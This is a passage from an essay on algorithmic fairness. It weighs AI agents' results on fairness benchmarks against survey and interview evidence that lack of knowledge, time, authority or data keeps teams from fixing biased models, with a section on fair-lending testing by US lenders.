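| Result | About 88% of pipelines, without a fairness instruction | Worse than expert pipelines | All gaps below 6 points |

These results are compatible. FairAgent had a numerical target and a procedure built to reach it, and the five LLMs achieved similar gaps, which suggests that the procedure mattered more than the LLM. Dai and colleagues say that their system greatly reduces the time and expertise people need, but they did not test this. Nobody without fairness training used the system in the experiments, so the study does not show whether a beginner would recognise a poor suggestion.

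A newer test supports the idea that agents do well with a clear target. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, May 2026) tested six research agents, all running on GPT-5.4. In two of the tasks, the agents were given data, a working model and a fairness measure to improve without losing accuracy. On Adult, they reduced a 17.3-point gap in selection rates to between zero and about 2 points, averaged over three runs. On COMPAS, the reoffending dataset, AIDE reduced a 24-point gap in error rates between racial groups to about 1 point, while the weakest agent still had a gap of about 10 points.

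AIDE had failed to improve fairness in the melanoma experiment, but it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the newer LLM. The COMPAS task also used a table instead of images, and AIDE measured its progress by the fairness gap, whereas such agents normally search for the pipeline with the best predictions. An agent that keeps whatever improves its score will probably improve fairness more when the score includes it than when one sentence in the instructions asks for it.

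Agents usually train a conventional model, but some researchers have LLMs make the predictions themselves. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, April 2026) found that conventional bias-correction methods were both fairer and more accurate than LLMs on tabular data. Earlier studies had favoured LLMs largely because their test sets were artificially balanced, which can make a model look much more accurate than it would be in use. Suppose a model correctly flags 80% of defaulters and wrongly flags 20% of everyone else. In a test with equal numbers of defaulters and non-defaulters, 80% of the people it flags will be defaulters. If only one borrower in ten defaults, only 31% of the people it flags will be.

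### Setting the goal and judging the result

If agents can close almost any gap they are given, a team's ability to choose the right gap matters more. The COMPAS task, for example, uses the average odds difference, which is usually the average of the difference in true positive rates and the difference in false positive rates. If group A's true positive rate is 10 points higher than group B's and its false positive rate is 10 points lower, the average is zero, even though group B has higher rates of both kinds of error. An agent could report complete success, and only someone who knew the formula would think to check the two rates separately.

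If one group in the Adult data really earns less than another, a model can select both at equal rates only by making mistakes about some people's incomes. Those mistakes might be acceptable when distributing job advertisements but not when estimating who needs financial help. The agents did not have to make this decision, because the researchers had already chosen the fairness measure.

An agent given a fairness target would not have found that the farm workers were missing from the lender's records either. In the hospital's case, somebody would have had to tell the agent to predict illness instead of cost.

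Agents could help with some of this. An LLM has probably been trained on more text about unequal access to health care than most data scientists have read, and a team could ask it which groups to compare or whether cost is a good stand-in for illness. *BIASINSPECTOR* (2025) describes agents that look for bias in tables of data and plan their analysis around the user's requirements. But people may have to ask the right question first. Bui and colleagues found that LLMs asked to look for sensitive attributes could recognise them as well in pipelines as in simple rules, yet when LLMs wrote the code themselves, they included those attributes in far more of the pipelines than the rules.

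## Knowledge compared with incentives, time and authority

An AI agent will close a fairness gap only if somebody asks it to, and a team may not ask even when its members know what to ask for. They may lack the time, the authority to delay a launch, or a record of who belongs to which group, or they may disagree about what a fair result would be.

### The case for knowledge

The simplest argument for putting knowledge first is that teams cannot fix a problem they don't know about. If the developers of the hospital model never wondered whether cost was a good measure of need, another six months would only have helped them predict cost more accurately. The argument is sound, but it shows only that knowledge is necessary, not that a lack of it is the usual reason systems turn out biased.

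Deng and colleagues write that surveys often find a lack of knowledge and training to be practitioners' top challenge, citing six papers. At least three of the six offer little support for this. Voria's group asked people to rate fairness practices, not obstacles, and concluded that most respondents were knowledgeable. In *Who Speaks for Ethics?*, Olson, Fischer and colleagues (2025) asked 217 software practitioners about ethical problems at work but did not ask them to rank the obstacles. In *Ethics in the Age of AI*, Pant, Hoda and colleagues (2023) asked 100 AI practitioners an open question about the main barriers and sorted the answers into types.

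In that last survey, 13 people mentioned cost, 13 mentioned a lack of time to apply ethical principles, and eight mentioned a lack of time even to understand them. Others said they or their colleagues lacked knowledge. But the researchers noted in a working memo that these answers were not detailed enough to show what kind of knowledge was missing.

The best survey evidence that lack of knowledge is a challenge still comes from Khan and colleagues, whose respondents agreed on lack of ethical knowledge more often than on any other challenge. The researchers broke the answers down by occupation for 81 of the 99 respondents. All 52 practitioners in this group called lack of knowledge a challenge, as did 28 of the 29 lawmakers. Business interest came last of the 15 challenges, although 56 of the 81 still agreed that it was one.

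The same people answered differently when the researchers asked how much damage seven of the challenges did. Business interest was not among the seven. For fairness, 82% rated "extra constraints" as a major or catastrophic problem. This category covers office politics and interference by managers, though it also includes lack of information. Respondents were less worried about lack of ethical knowledge. About 52% thought it had at most a moderate effect on transparency, and 40% thought the same about accountability. Khan and colleagues suggest that training could close this knowledge gap fairly quickly. Their scale is awkward because it treats every moderate problem as short-term and every major one as long-term. Still, people can agree almost unanimously that a problem exists while believing that another does more harm.

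### Time and money

Deng and colleagues also describe weak organisational support as perhaps "the most salient challenge" in responsible AI, so their review in effect ranks two obstacles first. They trace complaints about weak support from early studies, including interviews that Rakova and colleagues published in 2021, to work from 2025. In these accounts, companies that compete on speed and profit leave few resources for anything that does not help launch a product.

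The product team usually sets the timetable and budget, and whoever tests for fairness has to work within them. In studies from 2024 and 2025, practitioners said they could make only superficial checks for bias and would have been able to do deeper analyses with more time. Lack of time, rather than ignorance, held them back. Companies also assign their engineers to the main model first, leaving few for fairness testing. Practitioners in several studies said that colleagues therefore avoided responsible AI and chose work with better resources. These constraints are tighter at start-ups. In a 2021 study, people at small firms agreed that they should check their models for bias, but the firms were struggling to survive.

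Earlier research, as summarized in *Beyond the Algorithm*, a 2026 study of practitioners, found that many practitioners know about principles such as fairness but struggle to apply them because of vague guidance, limited institutional support and conflicting incentives, and that a lack of training makes these difficulties worse.

Olson and colleagues asked respondents what mattered most when their company developed new features. Fourteen of the 22 who chose deadlines and 14 of the 25 who chose investors' expectations said that this priority interfered with ethical considerations, though these groups are small. Most respondents (103 of 180) chose high standards of quality, which is also the answer that reflects best on their employer.

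People can blame a lack of time at least as comfortably as a lack of knowledge. An engineer who does not know how to test for fairness can truthfully say that she is busy, and she may never find out whether a free week would have helped. People who had begun testing and had to stop are more convincing when they blame a lack of time, because they can say what they would have done next.

### Seeing a problem without the power to fix it

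Some practitioners have noticed a problem and have time to deal with it, but somebody else makes the decision. In Olson's survey, 123 people said their employer's software raised ethical issues. About a quarter of them (30 of the 121 who answered) could rarely or never intervene when they noticed one. Of those who answered a question about raising concerns with senior colleagues, 27% said doing so rarely or never changed the product. More than a third of respondents had worked for an employer that asked them to contribute to software they considered unethical.

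Widder and colleagues had earlier surveyed people who already cared about ethics in software. According to Olson and colleagues' summary of that study, engineers who wanted to act on a concern often had to overcome organisational barriers through personal initiative, which was harder for people in precarious financial positions. An engineer whose visa or mortgage depends on the job has a good reason to keep quiet, however much she knows about bias.

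This evidence has two limitations. Olson's respondents worked on all kinds of software, only 14% were data scientists, and the concern they described most often was privacy. The researchers also asked about intervening only if a respondent had reported an ethical issue. Another 88 respondents said their employer's software had no ethical issues. Some of them presumably worked on harmless products, but others may have missed a problem. Excluding people who missed a problem makes lack of awareness look less common, relative to lack of authority, than it is.

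### Missing data

A team with plenty of time, skill and authority still cannot compare approval rates by ethnicity if nobody has recorded ethnicity. Data problems were also the most common complaint in Pant's 22 interviews, more common than trouble understanding bias or fairness, which ten people had. In Cowgill's experiment, most of the bias came from the data.

Lenders in the United States have found a partial solution. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists about how lenders test for discrimination. Outside mortgage lending, lenders generally have no record of their customers' race, so they estimate it from surnames and addresses. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, had published a paper on the method, and many companies took this as permission to use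 it.

Such estimates can hide part of a disparity. Suppose a lender approves 60 of 100 applicants from one group and 40 of 100 from another, and the method assigns 20 people from each group to the wrong one. If these mistakes have nothing to do with who gets a loan, the lender will calculate approval rates of

- 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56% for the first group
- 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 60% = 44% for the second group

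The gap looks like 12 points when it is really 20. An analyst who knows this can adjust for it, so knowledge can make up for some of the missing data.

Data can also be missing partly because a company prefers not to have them, though the gap is still a real obstacle for the analyst. Black and colleagues note that lenders are allowed to ask borrowers about their race but generally avoid it, and that an accepted way of estimating race gives them less reason to ask. Nobody has a comparable method for disability. One engineer said that firms were "not very interested" in working out how to test for characteristics other than race and sex, because the regulators seemed satisfied.

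### Disagreement that looks like ignorance

People who understand fairness well can still disagree about it, because the common measures conflict and each has sensible defenders. A researcher who expects one answer may mistake a different view for a lack of knowledge.

Khan and colleagues may have made this mistake. Fairness ranked fifth among the lawmakers' principles but seventh among the practitioners', and they suggested that practitioners had a limited understanding of it. But nearly the same share of each group considered fairness important: 39 of the 52 practitioners (75%) and 21 of the 29 lawmakers (72%). Fairness ranked lower among practitioners only because they rated other principles even higher, which is not evidence that they understood it poorly.

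A Dutch survey found a wider spread of views. Altamirano and colleagues asked 73 researchers who use machine learning in public health to define algorithmic fairness. 21 described equal treatment, 20 described protecting people with certain characteristics, and 14 described fair outcomes. Altamirano and colleagues call these definitions fragmented. But equal treatment and equal outcomes are competing ideals, and a course would not make either one correct.

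The respondents' priorities could also conflict. On average, they cared most that a model's recommendations should not be worse for any income group, and next that they should be equal across groups. Suppose a screening model finds 80% of cases of an illness among both rich and poor patients, and a new model would find 95% among the rich and 85% among the poor. If "not worse" means no worse than before, the first priority favours the new model and the second favours the old one, so two well-informed doctors could still disagree about which to use.

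Some odd answers, though, reflect a gap in knowledge rather than a considered view. One example is the AI researcher in Pakistan who thought a model was fair if its accuracy exceeded 80%. A reasonable way to tell the difference is to ask people what they are rejecting, which none of the large surveys did. Someone who can explain why a colleague wants equal approval rates, and why she does not, disagrees with the colleague rather than being unaware of the alternative.

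### Not knowing and not doing

Altamirano and colleagues collected their 73 responses between February and August 2025. They approached researchers they found through publications and professional networks, and also advertised. Thirty respondents worked at universities, 20 at hospitals, 16 in government and only one in the private sector, so the results may not hold for companies.

The main finding is that 79% of respondents (58 people) reported little to moderate understanding of algorithmic fairness. Of these, two said they did not understand it at all, 31 understood it minimally and 25 moderately. If a moderate understanding is enough for most projects, fewer than half the respondents had too little. According to the paper, about 70% had little or no training available, and 37 people said that their organisation had no programme. Nobody kept up with the subject through internal training.

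Only ten people (14%) used fairness measures and eight had somebody outside the project review their work, although 49 ran a sensitivity analysis to check how results varied. About 81% did little or no fairness monitoring once a model was in use.

Altamirano and colleagues interpret these results using three theories of how people put knowledge into practice. The *knowledge-to-action cycle* describes steps such as adapting knowledge to the work, dealing with barriers and checking that a change lasts. The researchers conclude that the process stalls at implementation and monitoring. The *knowledge–practice gap* is the difference between what a field knows and what people routinely do. Useful knowledge seldom becomes routine unless someone adapts it to the work and the conditions support it. One example of this gap is a researcher who has never heard of equalized odds. The *knowing–doing gap*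 exists when people know what to do but their organisation still doesn't do it. Staff may treat talking about a problem as solving it, fear the consequences of acting, or focus on a metric, such as accuracy, that doesn't capture the problem.

The survey shows signs of both gaps. At least 54 of the 73 respondents had noticed some form of bias in their work, such as differences in accuracy or groups underrepresented in the data. But 53 did little or nothing to correct bias, so at least 34 must have noticed a problem and hardly acted on it. Indifference does not seem to be the reason, since 65 of the 72 who answered said they would give up some accuracy for fairness.

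Some of those 34 may have known how to correct the bias but lacked support, while others may have noticed it but not known what to do next. The researchers believe that incentives favour accuracy, which is plausible, but they did not ask about rewards or deadlines in their survey. They matched the answers to the theories afterwards and describe the links in their framework as interpretive.

Structured training was rare outside hospitals, and hospital staff also reported more effort than staff at other institutions to involve different kinds of people in a project. Training may have led to better practice, but it is just as likely that hospitals, where errors harm patients directly, had stronger reasons both to train staff and to consult a wider range of people.

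### When the law compels the work

If missing incentives were the whole problem, it should have disappeared among US lenders, who have a strong reason to care about discrimination. Two laws, from 1968 and 1974, forbid *disparate treatment*, such as refusing somebody because of their race. They have also long been understood to forbid *disparate impact*, in which a practice disadvantages a group without a good business justification. (Toolkits also use this second term for the ratio of selection rates.) Federal examiners visit lenders and inspect their work without waiting for a complaint.

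Every participant in Black's study who worked for a lender subject to fair-lending laws described a specialist fair-lending unit, and these lenders almost always had a formal procedure for testing models. Participants made clear that legal risk was the reason. One lawyer said that without it, the firm "wouldn't even do this review". Participants worried more about examiners than about lawsuits. One who also knew the insurance industry had seen no regular testing there and expected none until the law required it.

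These interviews probably make the industry look better than it is. The researchers looked for people with experience testing for discrimination, so a lender that never tested was unlikely to be included. The Massachusetts Attorney General's allegation that Earnest never tested its models suggests that such lenders exist.

Because of the law, many lenders separate the people who build a model from the compliance staff who test it, so that nobody builds race into the model. Only the testers see the data on race, and the builders often aren't allowed to see even the test results. One engineer explained that if a model failed, the builders "would just be told to change the model", without learning what was wrong with it. A survey of these builders would find a serious knowledge gap, but training could not close it, because their employers created it deliberately.

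Some lenders have started to relax the separation. One lets builders run an automatic estimate of bias during development without seeing anyone's race, but limits how often they can run it, because someone who ran it 150 times could work out much of the hidden information.

#### What still goes wrong

The fair lending team can only advise. When it finds a disparity, it usually looks for a *less discriminatory algorithm*, a model that performs about as well with a smaller gap between groups. Business executives then decide whether to use it or keep the original model and accept the legal risk. Participants described long arguments about how much performance a lender should give up. Some model builders would accept no loss at all, and one participant had heard them insist that "a .000001 change in the AUC is meaningfully different".

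Another participant pointed out that lenders let a model's performance decline by 2.5% or 5% before they retrain it. If lenders accept a loss of that size as a model ages, it is hard to see why they should reject a smaller one that would reduce discrimination. More training in fairness measures would not settle this argument, because both sides understand the numbers.

Knowledge still makes a difference. The most common way to look for a fairer model was *drop-one* analysis, in which staff remove one feature at a time and retrain. Several participants thought this no longer worked for complex models. Suppose an applicant's postcode and employer both reveal her ethnicity. A model retrained without one of these features relies on the other, so the gap between ethnic groups barely shrinks, and the analyst may conclude that no fairer model exists.

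Other lenders under the same laws did more. One built many alternative models and used data on race only to choose among the finished versions. An engineer elsewhere said that a newer correction method was "way more impactful" than drop-one. The researchers did not measure any of these models, but the contrast suggests that lenders with similar legal duties can get quite different results, depending on which methods they know and are willing to risk using.

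Many lenders avoided newer methods because they feared that any use of race in building a model would count as disparate treatment. Black and colleagues think this fear is often mistaken. Regulators had not said clearly which methods they would accept or how large a gap was too large. Some teams used this freedom to experiment, while others did the minimum and concentrated on documents that would satisfy an examiner. One lawyer's firm often did not test ordinary models, partly because it was unsure what it would change if it found a disparity.

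The incentive has weakened since the interviews. The CFPB removed disparate-impact liability from the regulation that implements the 1974 law, although courts have consistently found that the law itself forbids disparate impact. Lenders still have the same specialists and methods, so if they stop looking for fairer models, that will be strong evidence that the participants were right about what motivated the work.

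### Whether blaming ignorance lets companies off

Some critics will object to the idea of a knowledge gap because, if unfair systems result from what engineers don't know, the fault seems to lie with the engineers. The company can then respond with an online course, which is much cheaper than delaying a launch or giving a fairness team the power to stop one. When the course fails, the company can say that it did its part. Pant and colleagues encouraged this reading when they described team-related challenges as practitioners' own shortcomings. In their survey of 100 practitioners, 34% said that formal education or training had prepared them only slightly or not at all to deal with ethics, which is reason to doubt that a course is enough.

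The criticism is right about the remedy but wrong about the diagnosis, because a team can lack knowledge without being at fault. The employer decides whom to hire, what they have time to learn, and whether they may talk to the loan officer. American lenders acquired fairness specialists because the law held the lender responsible, not the data scientist. Olson and colleagues argue that companies cannot keep relying on individual initiative without institutional support. Deng and colleagues want companies to treat the necessary skills as part of their basic infrastructure, with permanent staff and clear responsibility for results.

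Politeness is also a bad reason to avoid discussing what individual engineers don't know. An engineer with enough time and a sympathetic manager can still compare two accuracy figures and wrongly conclude that a model is fair, and someone has to tell her about the mistake.

### Why complaints cannot rank the causes

These obstacles affect each other. A company that rewards only speed gives its staff little reason to learn about fairness, and some firms have a reason not to learn. One lawyer in Black's study said that testing without a legal requirement could increase a firm's legal risk, presumably because the results would be evidence against it. Of the eight people in Pant's survey who lacked time to understand ethical principles, five also lacked time to apply them. Knowledge can change incentives too. Another respondent in that survey said that because ethical principles are hard to audit,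 "there is no real incentive to introduce them". If an analyst can measure a fairness gap, managers can set a target for reducing it.

The causes are hard to rank by counting how often they are mentioned. *Ethics of AI* and Deng's review both counted the studies that mentioned each challenge, but many of the papers in Deng's review mentioned more than one. Counting the people who mention each cause is no better, because people complain about the obstacle that stopped them and may never reach the next one.

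A survey can rank lack of time above lack of knowledge even when more teams lack knowledge. Suppose that 50 of 100 teams have no time to test for fairness, and that 60% of teams, both with and without time, don't know how to do it properly. The 50 teams without time never start, so they complain about time. Of the 50 that do start, 30 find that they don't know how and complain about knowledge, while the other 20 succeed. The survey would count 50 complaints about time and 30 about knowledge, although 60 teams lack knowledge.

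The complaints would also be a poor guide to what to do. If every team had time, 40 would succeed, and if every team had the knowledge, 50 would. With both, all 100 would succeed. That is a gain of 80 teams, although time alone would add only 20 and knowledge alone only 30. The remaining 30 teams need both, so neither obstacle is the main one for them. To find the real numbers, researchers would have to give some teams more time, some more training and some both, and then compare the models they build.
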